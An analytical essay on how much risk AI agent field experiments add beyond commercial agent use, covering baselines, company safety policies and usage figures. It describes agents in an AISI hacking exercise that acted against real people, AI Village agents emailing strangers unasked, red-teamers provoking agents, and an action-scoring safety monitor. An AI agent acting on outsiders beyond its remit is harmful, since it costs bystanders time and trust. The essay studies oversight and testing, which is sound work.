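# The marginal risk of AI agent field experiments compared with commercial agent deployment

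## What is being compared

Since 2025, a handful of research groups have given AI agents email accounts, money and loosely worded goals, and let them act in the real world to see what they do. Companies and private users run far more agents, which write code, answer customers and handle errands online. The marginal risk of the experiments is the danger they add beyond what commercial agents already pose. Defenders and critics of the experiments disagree about how large that risk is, and any estimate depends on which activities count as experiments and which as commercial deployment.

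An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions over many steps, such as running code, browsing or sending messages. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, describing an agent as an entity powered by a language model that can plan and act towards goals over repeated rounds. The same model usually also answers questions in a chatbot. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, which *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith) describes for one long-running experiment. The program sends the model a prompt containing a description of its situation, the available tools, its own notes from earlier sessions and the latest events. The model replies with one choice of tool, such as a click at certain coordinates. The program carries out the click, takes a screenshot, sends that back with a new prompt, and repeats this for hours.

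The same model can therefore be fairly harmless in one agent and dangerous in another. Much depends on which tools the agent has and whether a person checks its choices before the program carries them out. Autonomy usually means how far an agent acts without a person setting, approving or checking its steps. Shapira and colleagues placed their agents at level two on a scale from zero to five. The agents could send email or manage files unaided, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and a person should take over.

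### Experiments and deployments

In this debate, a field experiment is a study that deliberately lets an agent act on real people, websites, accounts or markets to observe its behavior. The term is looser than in economics, where it usually implies random assignment to a treatment or control group. Most agent runs have no control group. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, who followed one such project as an outside observer, calls it closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment.

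AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, runs AI Village, which gives agents from competing developers a shared group chat, a computer each and a new goal every week or so. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has put agents in charge of office vending machines, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to trip up a small group of agents that had email accounts and control of their own machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run hacking exercises in which the agents had a live internet connection.

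Commercial deployment is the use of agents by customers and businesses to get work done rather than to study the agents. In mid-2025, Labenz's *The AI Village* described nearly all of it as a person giving a single agent a task, judging the result and deciding what to do next. Products have since moved away from that pattern. For example, *Quantized AI 26/09* (Hahnekamp, 2026) reviews OpenAI's Dots, agents that run continuously in the background and may look for useful tasks on their own initiative, though their background research is read-only and further actions depend on permissions and approvals. Comparing the experiments with commercial use as it was in 2025 would therefore make them seem more unusual than they now are.

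### Closed tests and open ones

Researchers can also study an agent in a contained evaluation, a test meant to keep the agent's actions inside a closed environment, or sandbox, so that they don't affect people outside it. In Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business with simulated suppliers. AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which an agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data.

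Many setups fall between a sandbox and a shop on a public street. After Vending-Bench, Andon Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted to know how the simulated results would carry over to the physical world. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The snacks and payments were real, but the customers were Anthropic employees and the agent's email tool could not send real email. Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler, and the agent had no indication of this. *Agents of Chaos* is somewhat closer to a public setting. Its agents had working email accounts, but each ran on an isolated virtual machine, and most of the people they dealt with had signed up to provoke them. Such a design leaves few bystanders (people an agent affects who are neither its operators nor willing participants),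 whereas the shop on a public street has many.

In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) argued that closed tests often miss the changing details of the real world, and that anyone who wants agents to act safely there must first learn to test them safely there. They warned that an agent may do harm during such a test, and that contact with outsiders, some of them malicious, may bring out unsafe behaviour that nobody has seen before. They based their approach on the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed to match the containment of recombinant DNA experiments to the estimated hazard.

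For agents, Naihin and colleagues proposed a monitor, a second language model that reads each action the agent under test is about to take on the internet or the file system and scores its safety from 0 to 100. A score below a set threshold halts the test. They tried the monitor on transcripts from AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. It flagged 98.3% of the outputs it should have flagged, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct. However, the researchers wrote all 57 unsafe examples themselves, because a manual check of 100 real outputs had found none. These figures therefore measure how well the monitor recognised dangers its designers had already imagined, while the second of their two hazards concerns unforeseen dangers.

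An AISI exercise in July 2026 shows where the line between open and closed testing becomes hard to draw. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise compared two cyber ranges over 122 runs with seven models. Staff had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations, which AISI had not intended. AISI stresses that no agent broke out of the sandbox; the agents already had internet access.

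Giving an agent access to the outside world is a separate decision from having it affect people there as part of the study. The staff of AI Village made both decisions, because they want to see how agents organise events or raise money among real people. AISI made only the first, and the contact with outsiders during its test was an accident. An agent breaking out of a sealed sandbox would be a different kind of accident, because its testers would have made neither decision.

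By the definitions above, the AISI exercise was a contained evaluation, not a field experiment. Its containment was poor and relied largely on the agent's own restraint, and AISI has since said that good containment should not depend on that. Excluding the case makes the record of field experiments look better, but including it would blame field experimenters for a failure in a different practice. It seems best to treat it as evidence of what a capable agent with a live connection and few filters may do, without counting it in the record of field experiments.

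### Borderline cases

The definitions depend on the operator's purpose, and an operator can have more than one. One workable test is whether the operator would still have a reason to run the agent if nobody recorded or studied what it did.

Andon Market in San Francisco has a lease, a till and paid staff, and an agent named Luna chooses its stock, prices and opening hours. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls it "part store and part social experiment". In its launch statement, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs calls the shop a controlled experiment and says it is "not for economic opportunity". If so, the company would have no reason to keep the shop if it stopped observing it, and the shop is a field experiment whatever it earns. There is some reason for doubt, since Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired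 Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the start-up, and the company's profile on the site of its investor, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, mentions launching and scaling autonomous organisations alongside the research. But Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says the firm's main business is safety testing for the large AI developers before they release their models, and a shop that yields observations fits that business. The shop can serve both publicity and research, and neither purpose is a reason to count it as ordinary commerce.

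Andon Labs has since made field experiments and commercial deployment harder to tell apart. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), in September 2026 the company opened Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, to outside firms. It called this a research preview, meant to allow many more real-world experiments than it could run itself. A shopkeeper who hands a business to Pion to get the work done is deploying an agent commercially, but the shop is also a source of data for Andon Labs. On November 30, the company started fifteen small online businesses on Pion for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a benchmark in which models compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models ran five businesses each, with real bank accounts and no human help, and that all fifteen lost money.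 This was a field experiment because it aimed to rank the models, but people who bought from those websites were in the same position as customers of any other Pion business.

Hobbyists who release agents out of curiosity fit neither definition, because they have no work for the agents to do, and usually ask no research question and keep no systematic record. The usual tool in 2026 has been OpenClaw, free software that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging, memory and a computer. On a personal machine it has access by default to the owner's files and passwords. Moltbook, a social network for agents only, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, though the count does not separate them by their owners' purposes. Hobby releases are private and mostly unwatched, and they would continue if every research group stopped, so they belong mainly to the background against which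 the experiments should be judged. However, a commenter on *my pitch for the ai village*, an appeal for funds by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, feared that a successful Village would inspire copycats with no interest in safety. If that is right, some hobby releases are an effect of the experiments and should not be treated as background.

OpenAI's staged launch of Dots is commercial deployment, because the company would have reason to sell the product even if it learned nothing from the launch. OpenAI opened Dots to eligible customers on certain paid plans and left European subscribers to its Pro plan for later. This resembles an experiment, since a company that widens access in steps can watch for failures and learn from what happens to real people. Consent does not neatly separate deployment from experiments. People who receive messages from a customer's agent have not chosen to deal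 with it, just like strangers who hear from AI Village.

These cases show the limits of labelling a run as an experiment or a commercial deployment. The label depends on why somebody started the run, while the harm it may cause depends on the agent's tools, its goal and the people watching it. A supplier who receives a muddled order from an agent loses the same amount of time whether or not a researcher later reads the transcript. The researcher can prevent this loss only by reading in time to stop the order.

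### The three claims in dispute

Commercial agents already browse, write to people and spend money on a scale that no research group approaches. Defenders of field experiments therefore argue that a few dozen more agents barely change the total risk.

Critics reply that an experimental run differs from ordinary use, so the number of agents is the wrong thing to compare. They say experimenters give agents open-ended goals and unusual freedom, and impose the results on people who never agreed to take part. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar complaint after AI Village agents, told to perform random acts of kindness, sent an unsolicited thank-you email at Christmas 2025.

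The defenders also claim that if the experiment isn't run, society will still discover how agents go wrong, but only from products and private releases that nobody set up to study. Andon Labs argued similarly when it opened its shop, saying "we believe this future is coming regardless" and that it would rather go first while monitoring every interaction. Kokotajlo defends the Village in the similar hope that people outside the AI companies will make better decisions once they can see what agents can do and are inclined to do.

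## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Whether a few dozen extra agents barely change the total risk, as the defenders argue, depends on what one measures and which world one compares with. Marginal risk is the expected harm in the world with a given activity minus the expected harm in the world without it. Expected harm means each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added together. For a single field experiment:

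marginal risk = expected harm with the run − expected harm without the run

The baseline for marginal risk is the world without the run. Suppose the expected harm from a million commercial agents is $5 million a month, and a research group adds twenty agents with an expected harm of $200 each. The absolute risk is the total expected harm during the run, $5,004,000. The marginal risk is $4,000, or about 0.08% of that total, provided the run changes nothing else. The average risk per agent rises by less than half a cent, although the expected harm from each experimental agent is forty times the average for a commercial one.

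If there were only a thousand commercial agents, each as harmful as before, the same run would account for 44% of the total, but its marginal risk would still be $4,000. Growth in commercial use therefore lowers an experiment's share of the total without reducing the risk it adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

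In practice a run may well change other things. If it inspires copycats, the harm they do counts towards its marginal risk. If it leads a developer to fix a fault in a widely used model, its marginal risk may be negative.

### A six-step estimate for AI Village

One method for estimating marginal risk comes from the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much these models increase the risk of misuse compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. They adapted a method from computer security into six steps, and found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined had left the analysis incomplete. When some readers took "marginal" to mean small, Kapoor and colleagues replied that the word referred only to the comparison and that the risk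 itself might not be low.

Kapoor and colleagues designed the steps with deliberate misuse in mind, but the steps also apply to accidents. One example is AI Village at Christmas 2025, when its agents had the goal of performing random acts of kindness.

The analysis begins by identifying the threat, including who would cause the harm, how, and with what resources. Here the threat is unwanted email. An agent with a working email account and a vague goal can find a stranger's address, decide that the stranger deserves thanks, and send an email. Kapoor and colleagues object that people often group different dangers under a heading such as cybersecurity, so an outsider tricking a Village agent into revealing a password, for example, would need a separate analysis.

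The next two steps cover the existing risk and the existing defences. Marketers, fraudsters and other people's agents already send unwanted email, and recipients have spam filters. But these filters mostly screen for bulk advertising and known scams, and a polite, individually written thank-you message looks much like ordinary mail.

The fourth step in Kapoor and colleagues' framework is to examine the evidence of marginal risk. No customer had asked for the thank-you email, so no commercial agent would have sent it if the Village hadn't. All of the harm to the recipient, perhaps a few seconds and some annoyance, is therefore marginal harm. The framework also allows hypothetical baselines, such as a more restricted release of the same model, which here would be the same experiment with a person approving each outgoing email. This comparison is more useful because it isolates the harm of one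 design choice instead of weighing a small harm against the value of the entire project. Requiring approval would prevent researchers from observing what happens when unchecked messages reach people, but the drafts would still show what the agents tried to send.

Step five is to assess how easily people could defend against the new risk. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, whereas the Village's staff can change the instructions, limit the number of recipients or stop the run, though they cannot recall emails already sent.

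The last step is to state uncertainties and assumptions. A low estimate for the Village assumes that strangers find its emails no worse than a nuisance, that no outsider uses the agents for another purpose, and that few people copy the project. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. The second limitation matters especially for field experiments, because researchers run them partly to find behaviour nobody predicted.

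Estimates of this kind also go out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. By August 2026 OpenAI was revising its safety framework after its Astra model came close to the company's critical threshold for cyber capability (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

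### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

The 2025 paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines that AI developers tend to mix. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. According to the paper, a shift towards post-AI baselines can make each new model look safe enough while the models together become unacceptably dangerous.

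The argument that commercial agents are already everywhere uses a post-AI baseline, meaning it compares the risk of an experiment with the risk in a world that already has AI. This choice greatly lowers the marginal risk of some harms but hardly changes that of others. If a downloadable model will already explain how to break into a certain system, a second source of the same explanation adds little risk. But if one agent's muddled order has already wasted an hour of a supplier's time, a muddled order from another agent will waste another hour.

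*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the London research non-profit GovAI, applies this distinction to AI companies that might lower their safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. It sets out what would have to be true for the total risk to stay the same. For misuse, criminals would need to know about the rival's less safeguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. For accidents, the number of people exposed to a risky model would have to stay the same, which is unlikely when another company relaxes its safeguards. If one model carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double that chance.

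The harms a field experimenter has most reason to expect are accidents, such as muddled orders, unwanted messages and mistaken payments. These add to the harm that commercial agents already do, and measuring against a post-AI baseline does not make them any smaller. That baseline is more useful for defending an experiment against concerns about misuse, such as the criticism that it will show fraudsters what agents can do.

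### What company policies say

Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of these policies have changed since.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. The company rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the world might end up less safe if one careful developer paused while careless ones carried on. The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's own systems are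 relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

The policy attaches conditions to that argument. If Anthropic judges that the absolute risk across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because of the argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

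The same document uses a pre-AI baseline elsewhere. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons concerns models that can replace rare experts whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Using both baselines is defensible, because the 2023 comparison shows how dangerous a model is and the comparison with rivals shows how much the company could achieve by holding back. It would be a problem if the comparison with rivals replaced the 2023 comparison.

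The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section headed "Marginal risk". According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in 2026 and may not keep this wording. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, the company called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was still working on a framework for this.

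These policies concern the release and training of models, but their conditions would suit a research group that uses commercial agents as its baseline. The group could show that those agents have comparable freedom, keep tighter safeguards than the agents' operators do, and publish its estimate of the absolute risk as well as the comparison.

Other industries rely more on fixed limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit stays the same even if other manufacturers' aircraft crash more often. Comparative standards can also be strict. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of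 the art, so each safety improvement raises the standard for later systems.

### How permitted steps add up

When the baseline moves with current practice, risk can grow a great deal even if everyone obeys the limit on marginal risk. Suppose each new activity may raise risk by up to 10% of the current level. Each increase applies to a higher baseline than the last, so after ten activities the risk could reach 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times the starting level. A rule that allowed at most 10% above the original level would cap the total at 1.1 times that level, however many activities were added.

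The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* describes two ways such a rule fails. A developer can avoid the limit by taking smaller steps. A 33% increase in risk would break a 10% rule, but three successive increases of 10% add up to the same amount without breaking it. Several developers can also add risk at the same time, each within the limit. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, and a year at that pace would multiply the risk by 3.3. Williams and colleagues compare the effect to the frog that fails to notice slowly heating water, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called it "risk creep".

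Andon Labs has somewhat followed this pattern, moving from a simulated vending machine to an office shop, then to a public one, and then to fifteen online businesses at once. Each project looks like a moderate extension of the one before. Nobody has measured the risk at each stage, so the factor of 2.6 illustrates the rule and is not an estimate for Andon Labs. Risk may also grow more slowly, because an experiment's exposure ends with the run, while a model's continues as long as it is on sale, and because newer models may make fewer mistakes with the same freedom. The main thing that outlasts a run is the precedent it sets. A group could guard against that by comparing every new proposal with its first public experiment as well as with what commercial agents now do.

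### "Others already do this" and "someone else would"

Arguments for field experiments often move from the claim that others already do something to the claim that someone else would do it if the researchers did not. The second claim is a prediction about how other people would respond, so it needs different evidence from the first, which describes current practice.

Let h be the expected harm of a run, p the probability that not doing it would cause someone else to start a similar one, and r the expected harm of that replacement. Leaving out other side effects, the marginal risk is h − p × r. Existing commercial agents do not by themselves increase p, because they operate whether or not the run happens. Suppose h is $4,000 and r is $6,000 because the replacement would be more careless. The marginal risk is then $3,400 if p is 10%. If p is 90%, it is −$1,400, which means the run makes the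 world slightly safer.

*marginal risk is bs* considers the argument that others are already doing the same, using the example of a virus laboratory so badly run that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its staff learn that a second laboratory is equally careless, their own laboratory's monthly risk is still 1%. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity specialists do occasionally accept a similar argument when several laboratories already work with a virus and one more would add relatively little risk, but those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight.

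If one supplier declined to provide a commercial agent, another would often plausibly replace it, because a customer who wants invoices processed can go elsewhere. Replacement is usually less plausible for a field experiment. Hobbyists run their own agents whether or not AI Village exists, but few of them would take over its goals if it closed. Without Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, its suppliers and customers would not necessarily have dealt with another AI manager that year, although the company's remark that "this future is coming regardless" may well be true of AI-run shops in general. If a similar shop would have opened two years later, the experiment still adds two years of whatever harm it does.

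Predictions about replacement can also be self-fulfilling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Similarly, two research groups could each put their own marginal risk near zero because they expect the other to go ahead, even though neither experiment would happen if both held back.

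Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a different argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the company was founded on the idea that it could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. This argument depends on Anthropic changing what its rivals do, through published safety techniques and competition for staff who care about safety, rather than on a worse company taking its place. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Researchers who hope their findings will make commercial agents safer are making the same kind of claim, and to support it they need cases in which a company changed a product because of an experiment.

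### Small contributions to a collective harm

Even when marginal risk is estimated correctly, it can seem that nobody is responsible for a large harm. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI and a 10% chance of making it safe, where the first to succeed decides everybody's fate. The chance of disaster is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two. Each developer can therefore say that it adds less than three percentage points, and the three contributions add up to less than nine of the 89 points.

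Meta's 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, has the same problem. It counted a model as reaching the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model", so if two models could each make the scenario possible, neither would meet the test.

Derek Parfit examined cases like these in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes is to credit each participant with an equal share of the result. In Parfit's example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by raising a lift together. A potential rescuer can either be one of the four or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If somebody else is ready to take the fourth place, joining saves no additional miners and leaves the ten to die. Counting equal shares would still favor joining, because it credits the rescuer with twenty-five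 lives. Parfit agrees here with the defenders' method, which compares the world with and without an act and takes replacements into account.

Parfit rejects that method when it considers only what each act does by itself. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed, neither shot changes whether the victim dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither shooter did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own. He also considers it a mistake to ignore small chances, small effects and effects too slight to notice. He imagines a thousand torturers who each slightly increase the pain of the same thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony.

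Shelly Kagan, in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), replied that ordinary expected harm covers most such cases. If a shop orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales, each buyer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, which averages one bird per purchase. Julia Nefsky answered the same year that some collective harms have no sharp threshold. Mark Budolfson (2019) objected that real supply chains have so much waste and spare stock that a single purchase may have far less effect than this average.

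One more unwanted email is an easier case than Parfit's torturers, because the recipient notices it. If each email takes ten seconds to read and delete, 360 of them use up an hour of other people's time. That hour is lost however much spam those people already get, and ignoring it because each email takes so little time would be one of the mistakes Parfit describes. The harm is also small, and a careful estimate of marginal risk already includes it.

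A more serious harm would be that people stop reading messages from strangers, or take their addresses off the web. Kagan's approach is to estimate the chance that one more email makes someone do this. If someone gives up after ten thousand unwanted messages, each message has on average a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one that causes it. Budolfson's objection partly applies here, since filters catch a lot of junk and people get used to ignoring it. But an email from an agent may affect people more than an ordinary advertisement. AI Village's thank-you message drew an angry public post from its recipient, the programmer Rob Pike, which advertisements rarely do. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

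Parfit's argument about sets of acts applies even without the measurement. Together, people whose agents write to strangers make it harder to keep a public email address, and a research group whose agents do the same contributes to this, whatever its motives. How much this counts against sending the emails depends on what the group would lose by not sending them. If it could learn the same thing by writing to volunteers, or by having a person approve each message, it has little excuse. If it could not, it would have to show that the findings are worth the hour that strangers would spend in total on 360 emails, which is not a demanding standard.

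## The argument from the scale of commercial use

The argument that field experiments add little risk because commercial agents are already everywhere has three premises:

1. Commercial agents already act online in very large numbers.
2. Field experiments use the same models on similar terms.
3. Harm grows in proportion to activity.

If all three hold, one more experimental run adds almost nothing to the total harm from agents. Several companies publish figures that seem to show how widely agents are used commercially, but some of the most striking figures mainly cover other kinds of software.

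### How much agents do online

In June 2026 Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, announced that automated programs were requesting more web pages than people were. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that programs made 57.5% of requests. Cloudflare's chief executive had not expected them to pass half until the end of 2027. The French firm Thales puts the share at 53% and says programs overtook people in 2023. The two companies' findings differ partly because no company sees the whole web and the industry has no standard way of counting.

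Little of this traffic seems to come from AI agents. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead at the company, attributes much of Cloudflare's count to long-standing activities such as scraping and search-engine indexing. Her colleague Sandi Besen adds that a single question to a research agent can set off about twenty searches, so the request count also overstates the number of tasks. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write that "agent traffic" crossed a historic threshold when non-human traffic passed half of the total, which treats every bot as an agent. They also report that 52% of crawler requests in June were for AI training, where a program simply copies pages in bulk.

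HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) counts agents separately, defining them as systems that navigate pages, fill in forms and complete transactions. Agent traffic grew 7,851% in 2025, but from a very low base. In December, agents still produced only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, and crawlers and scrapers produced the rest.

The firm's chief executive, Stu Solomon, says in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) that about 2% of the online traffic the firm observed came from agents, and that about half of all traffic was automated. This is hard to reconcile with the report, because 1.7% of AI-driven traffic would be less than 1% of all traffic even if all the automated traffic were AI-driven. Solomon may have had later months in mind, but the 2% is more likely the report's 1.7%, rounded up and applied to the wrong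 total.

Both firms' counts also miss some agents that work through an ordinary browser and behave enough like a person to escape detection, and include some crawlers that falsely identify themselves as ChatGPT. HUMAN Security sees only its customers' websites, and more than 95% of the AI-driven traffic it recorded went to retail, media and travel companies. Cloudflare and HUMAN Security both sell tools for managing bots, so they benefit when website owners worry about automated traffic. This is a reason to rely more on their narrower measurements than on their headlines, although the growth is probably real.

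Developers' counts of their own users are more relevant to the argument. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June. OpenAI then began to publish a combined figure for Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for office tasks. It passed 10 million in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), and 40 million by mid-October, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). The October figure is about one in thirty of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI claims in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

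Some of this growth may come from how OpenAI packages its products and counts their users. In July the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, which introduced an agent to people who had not looked for one. 字母榜 complained that month in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that OpenAI had not explained what a person must do to count as an active user. The 40 million may include both people who tried an agent once and people who rely on several all day.

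Agent-hours are a better measure of exposure, the amount of activity that could cause harm. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents simultaneously at least once a week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June, users at the 99th percentile inside the company regularly used more than 60 agent-hours a day. Ordinary customers presumably use far fewer.

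As a rough estimate, suppose that OpenAI's agents work an average of one hour a week for each of 40 million people, or 40 million hours in total. An experimental agent that worked a forty-hour week would account for about one hour in a million, and a group of twenty for about twenty in a million. Including other developers' agents would make these shares smaller.

However, many commercial hours affect only the customer. An agent that tests a program on its owner's computer has few opportunities to bother strangers, whereas contact with strangers may be the purpose of an experiment. Even on the web, HUMAN Security found that 77% of agents' activity was on product and search pages and only 2.3% on checkout pages. If one commercial hour in a hundred involved acting on outsiders, the twenty experimental agents would account for about 0.2% of the activity that affects outsiders, instead of 0.002%.

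### Whether experiments use the same models on similar terms

The volume of commercial use matters to the argument only if an hour of commercial use resembles an hour of a field experiment. The two are most alike when researchers use a model that is already publicly available, keep the developer's default safeguards, and give the agent the kinds of tools, goals and supervision that customers give theirs. An Andon Labs shop on Pion can come close to commercial use, because outside firms can now run businesses on the same platform.

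An experiment that uses a public model may still lack the safeguards of a commercial deployment, because many of them, such as the approval step in OpenAI's Dots, are part of the product built around the model. A researcher who connected the same model to an email account through a simple loop would keep the model's trained tendency to refuse some requests but lose the approval step. If the experiment is meant to test what an agent does without approval, the researcher will leave that step out deliberately.

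Field experiments and commercial deployments can also differ in whether agents have access to money. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov in July 2026 that agents could not yet participate fully in the online economy because payment and liability problems remained unsolved. Four months later, Andon Labs gave agents real bank accounts for Make Me a Million-Bench. Some businesses may well do the same, but the use of agents by millions of people to write code or edit spreadsheets is not evidence about what happens when an agent controls a bank account.

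The comparison is weaker still when researchers test an unreleased model, which has no record of commercial use, or switch off a model's filters, as AISI did in its contained hacking exercise. The same problem exists in a milder form for a model in its first week on sale. Customers may have run it for millions of hours by then, but some of the resulting harm may not yet be known.

Commercial use also appears to be becoming more like the experiments. OpenAI estimated that by May 2026, a quarter of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. Johnston and colleagues report that this share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. A language model made the estimates, and they do not show how much freedom the agents had, since a long task can still be closely supervised. They suggest, however, that giving an agent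 a day's work is no longer limited to research.

Defenders can also point to commercial or private users who take greater risks than any research group, such as someone who gives OpenClaw free access to a personal computer full of passwords. Such users show that some agents outside research are at least as free as the experimental ones. But for the argument from scale to work, either agents must have operated on similar terms for a large part of those 40 million hours, or the estimate of commercial activity must be reduced to count only the agents that did.

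### From a share of activity to a share of harm

When the terms differ, a multiplier can represent the difference. Let s be the experiment's share of all agent-hours, and let k be its expected harm per hour divided by the average for all other agents. If agents work T hours in total and the others do an average harm of a per hour, the experiment causes s × T × k × a and the others cause (1 − s) × T × a. Dividing the first amount by the sum of the two removes T and a:

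experiment's share of expected harm = sk / (1 − s + sk)

If k is 1, the experiment's share of the harm equals its share of the activity, which is what the argument from scale assumes. The table below uses the two shares from the rough estimate above. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured k for a real experiment.

| Harm per hour compared with other agents (k) | One agent (s = 1 in 1,000,000) | Twenty agents (s = 20 in 1,000,000) |
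|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 50,000 | 4.8% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 95% |

A k of 1,000 is plausible. Suppose the average commercial agent causes a stranger minor annoyance once in 1,000 hours. A k of 1,000 would then mean one annoyance every hour, which an agent instructed to email strangers could easily cause. A k of 1,000,000 would mean one every 3.6 seconds, which is hardly possible for an agent that writes its messages one at a time. To do half of the total harm, a single agent would realistically have to risk causing something much worse than annoyance, so the case for very high values of k depends on rare severe events.

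The average harm from other agents may also be much higher than the harm from a typical one, because a few careless or criminal users can do most of the damage. If 99 of every 100 commercial hours did one unit of harm each and the remaining hour did 10,000, the average would be about 101 units an hour. An experiment that did 50 units an hour would then be fifty times as harmful as a typical deployment, but its k would be only about 0.5.

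Some people use agents to commit fraud. HUMAN Security describes a fraudster whose browser agent tried eleven times to add payment cards and six times to pay, apparently to find out which card would work. Including fraud in the average for commercial use makes experiments look safer by comparison. Fraud should be included if the aim is to estimate an experiment's share of all harm from agents. But a research group that wants to know whether its design is careful should compare itself with law-abiding customers, because an experiment could do less harm per hour than a fraudster and still be careless.

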